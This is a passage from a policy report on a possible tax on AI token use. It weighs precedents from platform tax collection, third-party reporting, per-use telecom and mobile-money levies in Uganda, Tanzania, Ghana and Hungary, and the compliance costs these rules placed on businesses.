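Both studies explain these results with a similar model. A business pays tax at rate τ on its declared revenue minus its declared costs. If it declares less revenue than third parties have reported, the tax office can detect the difference immediately. If it declares at least that much, the chance of detection depends on how plausible the rest of its return looks. A business that has to declare more revenue can keep its taxable profit low by declaring more costs. The change in its tax bill is:

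change in tax = τ × (added revenue − added costs)

Third-party reports force businesses to declare more revenue but give the tax office no direct check on their costs. In Ecuador, companies most often put their extra costs under "Other Administrative Costs", and in the American study the increase came mainly in "Other Expenses". Checking such entries requires an audit, an expense that third-party reports are supposed to avoid.

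A business can do this only up to a point. A profit of $100 looks more plausible on sales of $1,000 than on sales of $1 million, so a company that declares much higher sales and no extra profit may attract an audit. The Ecuadorian companies apparently did not think that risk was very great.

This problem would not affect every tax in the same way. The sales and lodging taxes that platforms collect apply to the price a buyer pays, with no costs to subtract. This partly explains why the results were strong for those platforms and weak for Form 1099-K, which is used to enforce a tax on profit. A complete report of sales would cover everything a sales tax applies to, and sellers could not offset it with invented expenses.

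The low response to the Ecuadorian notices is a separate problem that would also apply to a sales tax. The authority's records were incomplete and usually understated the true total, but they were evidence that a company had left out revenue. The authority still had to make the company act. When a platform collects the tax at checkout, the government doesn't have to pursue each taxpayer afterwards.

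### The $600 threshold that never took effect

Form 1099-K also shows how a reporting rule can fail before the tax office receives the data. Banks had to report card payments to businesses of any size, but payment apps and online marketplaces such as PayPal and Uber had to report a seller or worker only if that person received more than $20,000 in a year from more than 200 transactions. An Airbnb host who earned $60,000 from 90 bookings would not receive a form. GAO had found that many platform workers earned less than $20,000 from any one company.

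In March 2021, Congress lowered the threshold to $600 a year, with no minimum number of transactions, for payments from 2022 onwards. The Tax Policy Center's *The IRS's Christmas Gift to Airbnb and PayPal Is a Loss* reports an official forecast that the change would raise $8.4 billion through fiscal year 2031. The IRS expected to receive about 44 million of the forms in 2024, an increase of about 30 million. Together, these forecasts imply roughly $30 in tax a year for each extra form.

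Many of those forms would have gone to people who owed nothing. The form shows total payments rather than profit, so someone who bought a sofa for $1,500 and later sold it for $800 could receive one. The IRS found that its own guidance did not explain how to report such a loss. The law exempted gifts and shared expenses, but a payment app would have to tell a friend's share of a dinner bill from a payment for work.

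The IRS postponed the change in December 2022, about a month before platforms had to send the first forms, and again in November 2023. Its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told Congress in 2024 that he did not want taxpayers to overpay or to receive forms they shouldn't, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *On Form 1099-K delays, Werfel says IRS must protect taxpayer rights*. Later that year, the IRS (2024) announced that it would lower the reporting threshold gradually, to $5,000 for 2024, $2,500 for 2025 and $600 from 2026.

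GAO found no documentation of how the IRS had chosen the $5,000 figure, and IRS officials said they had not analysed how many people different thresholds would affect. Some platforms told the agency that a $5,000 threshold would still capture about 97 percent of reportable payments, but they did not provide the supporting analysis. If they were right, lowering the threshold from $5,000 to $600 would have added many small sellers to the reports but very little money. In 2023 GAO had also found that the IRS had no plan to analyse the additional forms to guide its enforcement.

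Republicans in Congress objected both to the $600 rule and to the way the IRS had delayed it. In *Saving Gig Economy Taxpayers Act* (2024), a report on a bill to repeal the rule, the House Ways and Means Committee's majority argued that the IRS had no authority to set its own thresholds and that the repeated delays showed the rule was unworkable. The majority also cited an official estimate that people earning less than $200,000 would bear 90 percent of the tax burden. But the rule did not create a new tax, so much of that burden was tax these people already owed.

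In 2025, Congress restored the old threshold in the One, Big, Beautiful Bill, a broad tax and spending law. The IRS (2025) confirmed that the change was retroactive, so the $600 threshold never applied. National Taxpayers Union's *Victory for Taxpayers*, which welcomed the repeal, gives the official estimate of its cost as $8.863 billion over ten years. That estimate assumes the IRS would have fully enforced the $600 rule, which is doubtful given the agency's record.

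Unlike the marketplace laws for sales tax, the $600 rule would have created work for both the platforms and the millions of people who had to interpret the forms. That probably made the rule harder to defend politically, especially because each form was expected to bring in so little revenue.

### Checking a report of AI use

A government could require API providers to report how much each customer uses and then ask the customers to pay a token tax themselves. It would then have to pursue each customer who didn't pay, as the authority in Ecuador did. Alternatively, it could make API providers collect the tax and use reports from other companies to check that the providers pass on the right amount. Such checks only work for quantities that somebody else also records.

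| Quantity | Main record | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to business customers | API provider | Customers' expense records; banks and card processors |
| Sales to consumers | API provider | Banks and card processors, usually as a total |
| Hours of rented hardware | Compute provider | The API provider's payments for the hardware |
| Tokens billed by quantity | API provider | Customers' invoices |
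| Tokens used for free or under a flat subscription | API provider | Only a rough limit based on hardware use |
| Purpose of the use | User | Sometimes the API provider, if it examines the text |

Sales to businesses are probably the easiest to check because the buyer and the seller have opposite incentives. A business that deducts its AI bill wants to declare the full amount, while a provider evading tax wants to declare less. Ecuador's tax authority relied on this when it added up the purchases that companies reported from each supplier. Consumers don't usually deduct chatbot subscriptions, so the government would have to rely on payment companies to check those sales.

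Token counts are harder to confirm. Customers have a reason to complain if a provider bills them for too many tokens, but they won't know if it reports a lower figure to the government. An auditor could compare that figure with customers' invoices, but invoices for flat monthly subscriptions may not list tokens.

A compute provider's records would give an auditor only a rough check on token counts. If an API provider rented 1,000 chips for 30 days, it had 720,000 chip-hours available. An auditor could estimate how many tokens those chips might have produced, but the estimate would depend heavily on the model and on how much of the time the chips were busy. A provider that runs its models in its own data centres would have no separate compute provider to supply the records. A tax set as a percentage of the price would therefore be easier to verify than a fixed charge per token, at least for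 services that customers pay for.

A token tax without deductions would also prevent taxpayers from claiming offsetting costs, which weakened reporting in Ecuador and the United States. Exemptions could bring the problem back. If research use were tax-free, a company might describe commercial work as research, and the provider could not tell from the company's spending whether that was true.

The rules for Form 1099-K also suggest a way to deal with resellers. When a company receives card payments on behalf of independently owned franchise stores, the bank reports the total paid to the company, and the company reports the amount for each store. An API provider could similarly report how much a reseller bought, and the reseller would then report its own customers. The government would still need another source to check the reseller's markup and who its customers were, because the provider's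 report would cover neither.

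## Where have charges on each use of a network failed?

Marketplaces did well at collecting taxes on purchases such as a weekend stay or a pair of shoes, where the tax was a modest percentage of the price. A charge on each AI query would apply to much smaller and more frequent transactions. Its closest precedents are charges that governments told telecom and payment companies to collect by the day, the gigabyte or the transfer. Uganda, Tanzania and Ghana introduced such charges and later repealed or reduced them, and Hungary dropped its plan before it took effect. The reasons differed and did not always include low revenue.

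### Uganda: the same apps without the tax

From July 2018, Ugandans had to pay 200 shillings (about 5 US cents) for each day they used any of more than 50 social media and messaging apps, including WhatsApp, Facebook and Twitter. Telecom companies collected the charge through mobile money, a service that lets people store and send money by phone. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019) report in *Taxing dissent* that President Yoweri Museveni said he wanted the tax to reduce "gossip" as well as raise money, and that critics saw it as an attempt to suppress dissent before the 2021 election.

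According to Daniel Mwesigwa, the finance ministry first projected that the tax would raise up to 486 billion shillings a year by 2022, then lowered its forecast to 284 billion. The tax raised 49.5 billion shillings ($13.5 million) in its first year, about 17 percent of the lower forecast, and $16.3 million in its second. At 200 shillings a day, the first-year revenue means that roughly 680,000 of the country's more than 13 million internet users paid on an average day. The lower forecast implied about 3.9 million.

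Doris Akol, who ran the Uganda Revenue Authority, blamed the shortfall in social media tax revenue on Wi-Fi and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a person's online activity from the network operator. The Citizen's *Uganda’s social media tax falls short of expected amount* (2019) quotes her explanation, but her agency had missed its target, so she had some reason to blame evasion rather than the forecast.

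Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld offer a partial check, because they measured how many people stopped using one of the taxed apps. They counted Twitter users who shared their location and compared Uganda with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other African countries whose Twitter use had followed the same path before the tax. The number of active users fell by 13 percent. It fell by about 17 percent among people without an Apple device, who were probably poorer, and by 18 percent among those who tweeted less than once a day. (These figures come from the working paper. The journal *World Development* published the study in 2022.)

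A 13 percent fall in use can't explain revenue 83 percent below target. Most of the shortfall must have come from people who kept using the apps without paying, or from a forecast that was far too high, and the data don't show how much each contributed. Twitter users may also have responded to the charge differently from WhatsApp users.

A second tax makes the evasion explanation more convincing. Alongside the social media tax, Uganda introduced a 1 percent levy on mobile money transactions, which it later halved. 256 Business News' *Uganda sees mixed fortunes from new telecom taxes* (2019) reports that this levy raised 104.75 billion shillings in the second half of 2018, about twice its target, while the social media tax raised 21.12 billion, less than a sixth of its own. The mobile money target may simply have been cautious. But operators carry out every mobile money transfer themselves,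 so customers could avoid that levy only by giving up mobile money, whereas they could avoid the social media tax by reaching the same app through another route.

Operators also had little reason to pursue people who avoided the social media tax. A customer who opened WhatsApp through a VPN still bought data from the operator, and it was the government that lost the tax revenue. In July 2021 Uganda replaced the daily charge with a 12 percent tax on internet data, which operators can collect without knowing which app a customer is using.

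### Tanzania: a levy larger than the original fee

Tanzania started taxing mobile money transfers and withdrawals in July 2021. Operators collected 10 to 10,000 shillings per transaction (less than half a US cent to about $4), depending on the amount. The government hoped to raise 1.254 trillion shillings (about $500 million) in the first financial year, according to The EastAfrican's *Tanzania reduces mobile money levy by 30 percent* (2021). The levy came on top of 18 percent VAT and a 10 percent excise duty on operators' fees, as GSMA's *Tanzania Mobile Money Levy Impact Assessment* (2023) notes. Payments to merchants, businesses and government were exempt.

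Tanzania's government cut the levy by 30 percent within two months, after public complaints. Quartz's *Tanzania is trying to get people to ditch cash for good* reports that the levy had raised about $28 million by then. At that pace it would have raised roughly $200 million in a full year, well short of the target.

Quartz also cites figures from GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators. Between June and September 2021, the cost of sending money to another customer of the same operator rose by 258 percent, the cost of transfers between operators by 133 percent, and the cost of cash withdrawals by 45 percent. The number of transfers between individuals fell by 38 percent, and people used more cash.

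GSMA's members lose business when people stop sending money by phone, so independent evidence is useful. *Assessing Tanzanians’ Response to the Implementation of a Mobile Money Transaction Levy*, a journal article, used data from the central bank and the telecom regulator and also found a significant fall in both the total amount transacted and the average per subscriber. It compared trends before and after the levy without a comparison country, so the estimate would include the effects of anything else that changed in mid-2021.

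The government cut the levy further and had withdrawn part of it by July 2023. When the finance minister announced that he was cancelling levies on transfers, he proposed to make up the lost revenue by spending less on conferences, training, refreshments and trips, according to Benjamindada's *Tanzania scraps mobile money transfer fees*.

### Ghana: a levy that lost its political support

Ghana's government proposed a 1.75 percent levy on electronic transfers, the e-levy, in its 2022 budget. The levy would exempt the first 100 cedis (about $10) a person sent each day. Parliament rejected the budget, which had not happened since 1981. The government lowered the rate to 1.5 percent, added exemptions and required mobile money companies and banks to deduct the levy starting in May 2022. It later reduced the rate to 1 percent.

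The levy was originally forecast to raise 6.96 billion cedis in its first year. Launch Base Africa's *Ghana’s Fintechs Exhale as Nuisance Taxes Finally Take Their Leave* (2025) reports that it raised 612 million in 2022, slightly more than a revised target. That was about 13 percent of the original forecast, scaled to the eight months the levy ran that year. Revenue then grew. ATL FM News reports 2 billion cedis in 2024 against a target of 2.1 billion, while a study described by MyJoyOnline gives more than 1.8 billion.

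*Ghana's e-levy*, by researchers at the International Centre for Tax and Development, attributes the levy's early shortfall to poor forecasting rather than poor collection. In 2024 the levy came close to a realistic target, which supports that view. It provided about 1 percent of Ghana's tax revenue.

*The Ghana E-Levy* (Carreras, Diouf and Niesten, 2024) found that mobile money use fell in the short term but increased in the long term, especially for payments to registered merchants, which were exempt from the levy. Mary Abounabhan points out that the recovery coincided with a cut in the levy's rate. So it isn't clear whether people got used to the levy, came back because it was lower, or shifted towards payments it didn't cover.

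The daily exemption partly protected poor people, as intended, but ICTD's research on informal workers found that the levy was still highly regressive, with the heaviest burden on low-income users just above the poorest. High inflation made this worse because the exemption stayed at 100 cedis. The researchers also found that people objected less to the rate than to giving money to a government they didn't trust to spend it well.

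By the December 2024 election, both of Ghana's major parties were promising to abolish the e-levy. Afrobarometer's *Repeal of the electronic transaction levy (e-levy) aligns with Ghanaians’ wishes* (2025) found that 79 percent of Ghanaians wanted it gone, including 86 percent of the poorest. Parliament unanimously backed the repeal in March 2025, even though the levy was raising money tolerably well by its last year.

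### Hungary: protest before the first payment

In October 2014 Hungary's government proposed a tax of 150 forints, about 60 US cents, on each gigabyte of internet traffic. Internet providers would have owed the tax, but critics expected them to pass it on to customers. The government had a tax problem to solve, because telecom companies paid tax on ordinary phone calls but not on calls made over the internet (Euronews, 2014).

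About 100,000 people protested against Hungary's proposed internet tax on 28 October, according to *Hungary’s Internet tax postponed but not yet abolished* (2014) by EDRi, a digital rights network that opposed the tax. The government offered to cap the charge at 700 forints a month for individuals and 5,000 for companies. Netimperative reports that most of the expected revenue, about $80 million a year, would have come from companies. An individual would have reached the cap after less than 5 gigabytes, so many households would have paid a flat fee of about $3 a month instead of a metered tax.

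The protests continued, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán shelved the plan on 31 October. He said the government had wanted to extend a telecommunications tax "but the people see an internet tax", according to The Next Web's *Hungary shelves internet tax plans following protests* (2014). Hungary never collected the tax, so the case provides no evidence about evasion or demand. It does show that the public can see a charge on each use as a tax on themselves even when the provider is legally liable for it.

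A gigabyte is also a poor measure of value. The tax would have been the same whether a gigabyte held part of a film or several years of somebody's email. Tokens have this weakness too, since a thousand of them could contain a medical answer or a joke.

### Why Airbnb guests kept booking

When platforms began collecting a 10 percent tax on Airbnb stays, bookings fell by only about 4 or 5 percent. Compared with the 38 percent fall in Tanzanian transfers, that might suggest that Airbnb guests care much less about price. But the two price increases were very different in size. A fairer comparison uses the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for each 1 percent change in price:

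elasticity = ln(use after ÷ use before) ÷ ln(price after ÷ price before)

In the first Airbnb study, guests paid 7.6 percent more and booked 3.6 percent fewer nights, so the elasticity was ln(0.964) ÷ ln(1.076), or about −0.5. The later study's figures give an elasticity of about −0.7. For Tanzania, the price of a transfer is the fee, excluding the money sent. The elasticity is ln(0.62) ÷ ln(3.58), or about −0.4, using the 258 percent rise in fees for transfers within a network, and about −0.6 using the 133 percent rise in fees for transfers between networks.

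These calculations are rough, and the Tanzanian one attributes the whole fall in transfers to the levy. Still, they suggest that mobile money users were no more sensitive to price than Airbnb guests, but faced a much larger price increase. At an elasticity of −0.5, a levy that added 10 percent to the fee in Tanzania would have cut transfers by about 5 percent.

Uganda's problem was different, since most people probably kept using the apps. Steady demand protects tax revenue only if people keep using the service where the collector can charge them. Airbnb guests who switched to a hotel would usually have paid hotel tax, and private deals were hard to arrange. But Ugandans could get the same service untaxed, and Tanzanians could use cash.

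### A telecom charge that has lasted

American telecom carriers have paid into the Universal Service Fund for almost 30 years. The fund spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on discounts for schools, libraries, rural health care and low-income households. Each carrier owes a percentage of its revenue from interstate and international calls and may pass the cost on to customers.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets this rate every quarter to cover the fund's costs. Let R be the money the fund needs and T the carriers' expected revenue, including the charges they pass on. The FCC subtracts R so that nobody pays the charge on the charge itself, and takes off another 1 percent for bills that go unpaid:

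rate = R ÷ [0.99 × (T − R)]

For the third quarter of 2026, T was $7.22 billion, according to TLP's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026). R was about $2 billion, which gave a rate of 38.8 percent. A carrier that passed on the whole cost would add about $3.88 to a $10 charge for interstate calls.

That is far higher than Ghana's 1.5 percent, yet the charge has survived. Several differences probably helped, although no study separates their effects. The rate began low, at about 6 percent in 2001. Customers pay the charge on their monthly bill rather than separately for each call. The carrier owes a share of whatever it earns, so it bears the loss if customers avoid the charge. The fund also has visible beneficiaries, including poor households, whose phone bills it usually cuts by $9.25 a month. Uganda's tax only made poor users' phones more expensive to use. Global Voices'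 *Access denied* (2018) cites an estimate that the tax would raise internet costs for the poorest Ugandans by 10 percent.

The American charge still has a problem with untaxed substitutes, because it covers voice services but not broadband, and people now communicate mostly over the internet. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that the phone revenue subject to the charge fell from about $80 billion in the 2000s to less than $30 billion, according to The Well News' *FCC Asks Congress for Universal Service Fund Reform*. Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026) notes that the fund's spending has been fairly stable, so the shrinking base is the main reason the rate rose from 17.9 percent in 2016 to 37 percent in 2026. The FCC has proposed a rate of 48.3 percent for the first quarter of 2027, the third record in a row, according to Neenan's *USF Contribution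 Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026).

People would have moved to internet messaging even without the charge, so this decline shouldn't be treated as tax avoidance. But as customers leave, a fund with fixed costs has to charge the remaining ones more, which gives them another reason to leave. The FCC slowed this process in 2006 by requiring internet phone services to contribute. Telecom companies now want large online services to contribute too, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the debate has spread to cloud providers and may extend to data centre operators.

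The charge also has a legal problem. The Supreme Court upheld its basic structure in 2025, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had lacked the authority to create the private company that administers the fund. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, explain that the ruling cancels only one quarter's rate, although its reasoning threatens the company itself. The ruling leaves in place the statute that requires carriers to contribute.

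### Which AI uses resemble these cases

AI customers differ enough that the same tax could work for some of them and fail for others.

| Feature of the charge | AI use closer to the failed levies | AI use closer to Airbnb stays or US phone bills |
|---|---|---|
| Untaxed alternative | A person who can switch between chatbots, including a foreign one or a model on their own computer | A company that has built one provider's model into its products |
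| Size relative to the price | A fixed fee per query on a cheap or free service | A small percentage of an existing bill |
| How users notice it | A payment before each day's or each query's use | A line on a monthly invoice |
| Collector's position | A network operator that has to identify AI use in traffic it merely carries | A provider that counts the use, sends the bill and owes tax on its own sales |

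Free chatbots are the hardest case for a tax on each use. People who now pay nothing would have to start paying, and the provider would have to collect payment details from them for the first time. If the provider paid the tax itself, it might limit free use. Uganda's experience suggests that poorer and less frequent users would be the most likely to stop using the chatbots.

A business paying for API access can bear a tax more easily. A 3 percent charge would add $300 to a $10,000 monthly bill, which is probably too little to justify rebuilding a product around another model. A company that spends $10 million a month would have a much stronger reason to look for an untaxed option. With an elasticity like Airbnb's, use would fall by about 1.5 to 2 percent, but nobody has measured that elasticity for AI.

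A fixed charge per token could also grow from a small share of the price to a large one without any change in the law. A tax of 20 cents per million tokens is 2 percent of a $10 price. If competition pushes the price down to 40 cents, the same tax is 50 percent, which is closer to Tanzania's levy than to a hotel tax. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this, but its revenue falls when prices do, unless use grows fast enough to compensate. Its tax base could also shrink slowly, as the American phone charge's did, if the law defined AI services too narrowly, for example by taxing sales of tokens but not software subscriptions that include AI.

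## What do these duties cost, and who pays?

An API provider that collected a token tax would have to pay to work out who owes the tax, file returns and answer auditors, and none of that spending would reach the government. There is a detailed record of such costs for American sales tax, because the laws that followed *Wayfair* required many more sellers to collect it.

### What sellers spent on sales tax

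For its final report on these laws, published in November 2022, GAO interviewed 14 businesses as well as trade groups and tax specialists. That is too few businesses to give an average cost, but their accounts show what they spent money on.

Twelve of them used, or planned to use, software that tracks sales in each state, finds the right tax rate and helps send in the tax. One business with about $20 million in yearly receipts paid about $8,000 for the software and $43,000 to connect it to existing systems. Another, with about $42 million in receipts, spent about $200,000 to connect its software. Large sellers often had such software already and generally paid only for the extra use.

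Businesses have to work out where they must register and which tax category their products belong to, because software doesn't do this for them. Thirteen of the 14 businesses spent substantial time researching these questions, alone or with paid advisers. One business that sold mostly tax-exempt goods spent about half its time managing the certificates that prove a buyer is exempt. An AI tax that exempted universities could similarly create paperwork for sales that bring in no tax.

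Audits became more expensive because several states can audit the same seller at once. Appealing often means travelling to the state and hiring a lawyer there, so some small businesses are reluctant to challenge a bill they think is wrong.

Sellers also remain liable for past errors, including those in their software. One business with about $40 million in receipts found that a programming mistake had caused it to underpay several states for roughly a year. It had to file at least 350 amended returns, and the mistake cost it almost $250,000 on top of the tax.

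For some small sellers, compliance cost more than the tax they collected. One told GAO that it spent $1,500 a month to send in less than $500. Another spent $2.25 for each $1 of tax, across 33 states and 39 months. These cases can't be typical of the whole system. GAO estimates that states collected $30.2 billion from remote sales in 2021, much of it through a few very large marketplaces. In the 13 states with suitable data, the average marketplace return that year brought in $4.9 million, compared with $126,000 for remote sellers overall.

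Marketplace laws save sellers much of this expense. Two of the 14 businesses sold only through marketplaces and did not need tax software. Another business switched to selling only through marketplaces to avoid the cost and risk of using tax software. But sellers pay marketplaces a fee, and a complicated tax can push small businesses towards the largest platforms. Small AI companies might likewise choose to sell through a big cloud company's marketplace if it handled a token tax for them.

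### Different rules in each state

The states did not coordinate their start dates, which ran from June 2018 to January 2023, with many falling within about three months of the *Wayfair* ruling. A seller that registered late could owe tax it had never charged its customers. One business could not afford to register everywhere at once, so it started with half the states where it was required to register. It paid the overdue tax there out of its own funds, plus penalties and interest in all but the two states that waived them. It registered in the remaining states a year later.

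Thresholds varied by state too. As of April 2022, according to GAO's earlier testimony, 22 states and the District of Columbia required a seller to collect tax once it had $100,000 in yearly sales or 200 transactions in the jurisdiction. Alabama's threshold was $250,000 and California's was $500,000, while New York required both $500,000 in sales and 100 transactions. A seller with exactly $100,000 in sales and few transactions had to collect in Illinois but not in Indiana, where sales had to exceed $100,000.

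States also count sales differently. Only some include tax-exempt sales or sales through marketplaces. The period they measure may be a calendar year, the previous 12 months or the previous four quarters. A seller may therefore need to keep several running totals. Between 10,000 and 12,000 local jurisdictions also charge sales taxes, sometimes with their own rates and rules.

The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, has criticised this patchwork. In *Marketplace Facilitator Laws*, Bhatt argues that states legislated hastily and created a burden that discourages compliance. Some businesses, Bhatt says, spend heavily to comply while others do little or nothing. Bhatt wants states to provide free tax software, base thresholds only on the value of final retail sales, and give businesses at least 30 days to comply after crossing a threshold.

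States have a good case for the laws, which bring in tax that buyers rarely declared and put online sellers on a more equal footing with local shops. Three quarters of the states that answered GAO's survey called their administration of the new rules a success. But businesses bear much of the cost of collection, so a system that is cheap for a state to run can still be expensive overall. GAO recommended that Congress consider setting national guidelines.

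Much of the extra cost comes from differences between states rather than from tax collection itself. Alabama lets remote sellers charge a single 8 percent rate that covers state and local tax, so they don't have to look up hundreds of local rates. Separate state taxes on AI would recreate the differences found in sales tax, while a national token tax could have one threshold and one start date.

### Why small firms pay more, and what thresholds do about it

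A business has to learn the rules and connect its software whether it has 50 customers or 50,000. If compliance costs a fixed amount F plus c for each customer, the cost per customer is F/n + c, where n is the number of customers. F/n shrinks as a business grows, so smaller businesses pay more per customer. About 74 percent of American businesses that sell mainly online or by mail order have fewer than five employees.

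Size thresholds spare the smallest firms, but only if the law measures size sensibly. If a state sets its threshold at 200 transactions, a business that sells $5 items would have to register after only $1,000 in sales, to collect $50 at a 5 percent tax rate. Iowa and Maine have dropped their transaction counts and use only the value of sales. The problem would be worse for AI, since a small application could send 200 requests to a model within minutes and owe its provider less than a dollar.

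A business below the threshold still has to monitor its sales as it approaches the limit, and its costs can jump once it crosses. Suppose registering in a state costs a seller $5,000 a year and the seller earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales. It would need another $25,000 in sales to recover the cost. Unless it expected to sell well over $125,000, it would do better to stop just below the $100,000 threshold. GAO heard of businesses that limited their sales in some states or stayed out of others to avoid the rules, but its interviews can't show how common this is.

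Platforms may have a similar incentive when they buy competitors. Tremblay and Mummalaneni (2026), in *Regulatory Incidence and Platform Fee Architecture*, note that an acquired platform can remain under a threshold if its owner runs it as a separate business. They give Etsy's purchase of the clothing marketplace Depop as an example, but companies also keep brands separate for ordinary commercial reasons, and the effect of thresholds on these decisions is an open research question. A law could reduce the incentive by applying the threshold to the combined sales of all companies under the same owner.

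New Jersey, Texas and Vermont have removed the threshold for platforms but kept it for individual sellers, according to the same commentary. This makes sense if a marketplace can spread the cost over all of its sellers, but a new marketplace with few sellers doesn't have that advantage.

### The cost of reporting in Europe

The European Union's DAC7 directive requires online platforms to report what their sellers earn. According to an impact assessment summary in the files of the Council of the EU, this would cost all platforms together about €875 million to set up and €100 million a year to run. The average running cost would be tens of thousands of euros per platform.

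The summary's one-off total is 8.75 times its yearly total, which gives a rough idea of the set-up cost per platform. If a typical platform spends €20,000 a year, for example, it would have spent about €175,000 on set-up, and the yearly total would cover about 5,000 platforms. The estimates rest on assumptions and on comparisons with earlier reporting rules, and a few very large platforms could pull up the average.

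According to the same summary, tax authorities would also spend about €200 million on set-up and up to €30 million a year. On these figures, platforms would bear about four fifths of the total set-up cost.

Britain introduced similar rules in 2023. The tax authority, HMRC, expected them to affect 2 to 5 million businesses that sell through platforms, with only a small burden on each. It phased in some of the platforms' duties to spread the initial impact. HMRC estimated its own cost at £36.69 million, including 24 full-time staff. That is about £7 to £18 for each affected seller, not counting what platforms and sellers spend.

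### Who pays after prices adjust

Fox and colleagues found that shoppers paid the full sales tax after the *Wayfair* laws, but other people may bear the compliance costs. If every competitor has to spend an extra dollar on each sale, prices will probably rise by about a dollar. If the cost is fixed and falls mainly on small firms, a small firm that raises its price may lose customers to a larger rival. Its owners then bear most of the cost. Customers may pay later if enough small firms close and the survivors face less competition.

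The cost of a tax can also depend on how a platform charges its fees. Tremblay and Mummalaneni point out that American sales tax usually covers a commission paid by the seller, because the seller builds it into the listed price. The tax usually doesn't apply to a fee that the platform adds to the buyer's bill at checkout.

Suppose a seller needs $80 for an item, the platform wants $20 and the tax rate is 10 percent. If the platform takes its $20 from the seller, the listed price is $100, the tax is $10 and the buyer pays $110. If it charges the buyer instead, the listed price is $80 and the tax falls to $8, so the buyer pays $108. In general, with a tax rate t, a seller's commission f and an amount m that the seller needs to keep, the tax is:

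tax with a seller's commission = t × m ÷ (1 − f)

tax with a buyer's fee = t × m

Tremblay and Mummalaneni calculate that Amazon could create just over $3 billion in value by moving its 15 percent commission from sellers to buyers, with $2.6 billion of that going to buyers. They do not subtract the states' lost tax revenue, which would be about $2.6 billion on existing sales, based on the commentary's figures of $345 billion in third-party sales and an average tax rate of 5 percent. Most of the gain would therefore be a transfer from state budgets to buyers.

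Yet most large American platforms still charge sellers. One reason may be that buyers dislike fees they can see. In December 2017 Patreon, which lets people pay artists and writers a regular subscription, announced that it would move most of its commission from creators to subscribers. Subscribers cancelled in protest, and Patreon reversed the decision within a week. Other platforms that moved charges from sellers to buyers could also lose customers, though Patreon's plan had nothing to do with sales tax.

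An API provider that sells to businesses might find it easier to avoid part of the tax. If a 3 percent tax applied only to the price of tokens, the provider could split a $10,000 bill into $8,000 for tokens and $2,000 for "platform access". The tax would fall from $300 to $240. A legislature could prevent this by taxing the whole bill, but that would also tax services such as storage or technical support.

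### What identity checks would cost cloud companies

In January 2024 the US government proposed that IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide largely because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. Its low estimate covers 25 companies, and its high estimate adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, although the department thought the rule would probably not affect most of them.

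A more useful range is about $18,000 to $97,000 a year, the sum of the department's figures for a company that has to carry out every task. Of this, checking a new customer costs only $39, based on 20 minutes of a manager's time. Between 60 and 80 percent of the total goes to work that does not depend directly on the number of new customers, such as updating the company's procedures and certifying them each year.

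The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, called these estimates far too low. One member calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme. Most sign-up systems collect only what a provider needs for billing, so the company would have to rebuild its system, hire a verification service and store identity documents securely.

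The coalition opposed the rule, so it had a reason to stress its cost. It also compared the $39 check with bank reviews that cost $500 to $4,500, but the comparison is loose because banks examine clients' finances in much more depth. Its criticism of the set-up estimate is stronger, because the department counted managers' and lawyers' hours but included nothing for engineers or software. GAO's interviews show that integrating software can be a major expense.

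ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds. But its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective, in which case even a modest cost would be hard to justify.

The following example applies the coalition member's $1 million estimate to a very large cloud provider and to a small firm that rents out GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. All the other inputs are assumptions.

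| | Very large cloud company | Small GPU rental firm |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost per year, spread over five years (assumed) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly revenue (assumed) | $100 billion | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.0002% | 4% |
| Increase needed on a $2 GPU-hour (assumed price) | $0.000004 | $0.08 |

If the small firm normally made a 10 percent profit, the programme would take 40 percent of it. Raising its price to $2.08 would recover the money only if customers stayed, and the large company would have almost no reason to raise its price. The large company's systems would probably cost more to change, but even if it spent 100 times as much as the small firm, that would be only 0.02 percent of its revenue.

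The result depends heavily on the cost estimate used. The department estimated that developing a programme would cost $9,440. Spread over the same five years, that is about 0.04 percent of the small firm's yearly revenue. A government would need to find out which estimate is closer to the real cost before judging the effect on competition.

The department considered exempting small companies but decided against it because malicious customers could use the exempt providers. An exemption threshold that works well for a tax may be too high for identity checks. Exempting a provider with $1 million in annual sales from a 3 percent token tax would cost the government at most $30,000 a year, but one dangerous customer of that provider could do far more damage.

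Small providers could have shared the fixed cost, because the proposal would have let a company adopt another provider's identification programme. A company could also have applied for an exemption if it had other measures against abuse. The coalition wanted clearer guidance on that exemption, along with safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from penalties if it follows specified steps. It argued that without these, cautious companies would collect more personal information than necessary and small ones would face constant legal uncertainty.

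## What data do governments get from intermediaries, and can they use it?

A government may be unable to confirm that a platform has paid the right amount of tax, even when it has. For example, economists assumed almost full compliance under Airbnb's voluntary collection agreements, but a city's ability to check this depended on what its agreement let auditors see.

### What Airbnb let tax officials audit

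*Airbnb Agreements with State and Local Tax Agencies* (Bucks, 2017) examined twelve agreements that governments had made public, out of more than 275. Dan Bucks, who wrote it, used to run Montana's revenue department and, before that, the Multistate Tax Commission. The report is presented as independent, but the American Hotel & Lodging Association (AHLA), whose members compete with Airbnb, published it.

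Airbnb's tax agreements typically barred officials from auditing its full books. Airbnb gave auditors transaction data without hosts' names or addresses. Fortune (2017) reports that the agreements also shielded hosts from audits, did not require them to pay back taxes, and in some cases banned the tax agency from talking to the media. According to AHLA's *Time to end Airbnb’s secret and voluntary tax deals*, an agency could use the data only to verify the tax and could not share it with other agencies.

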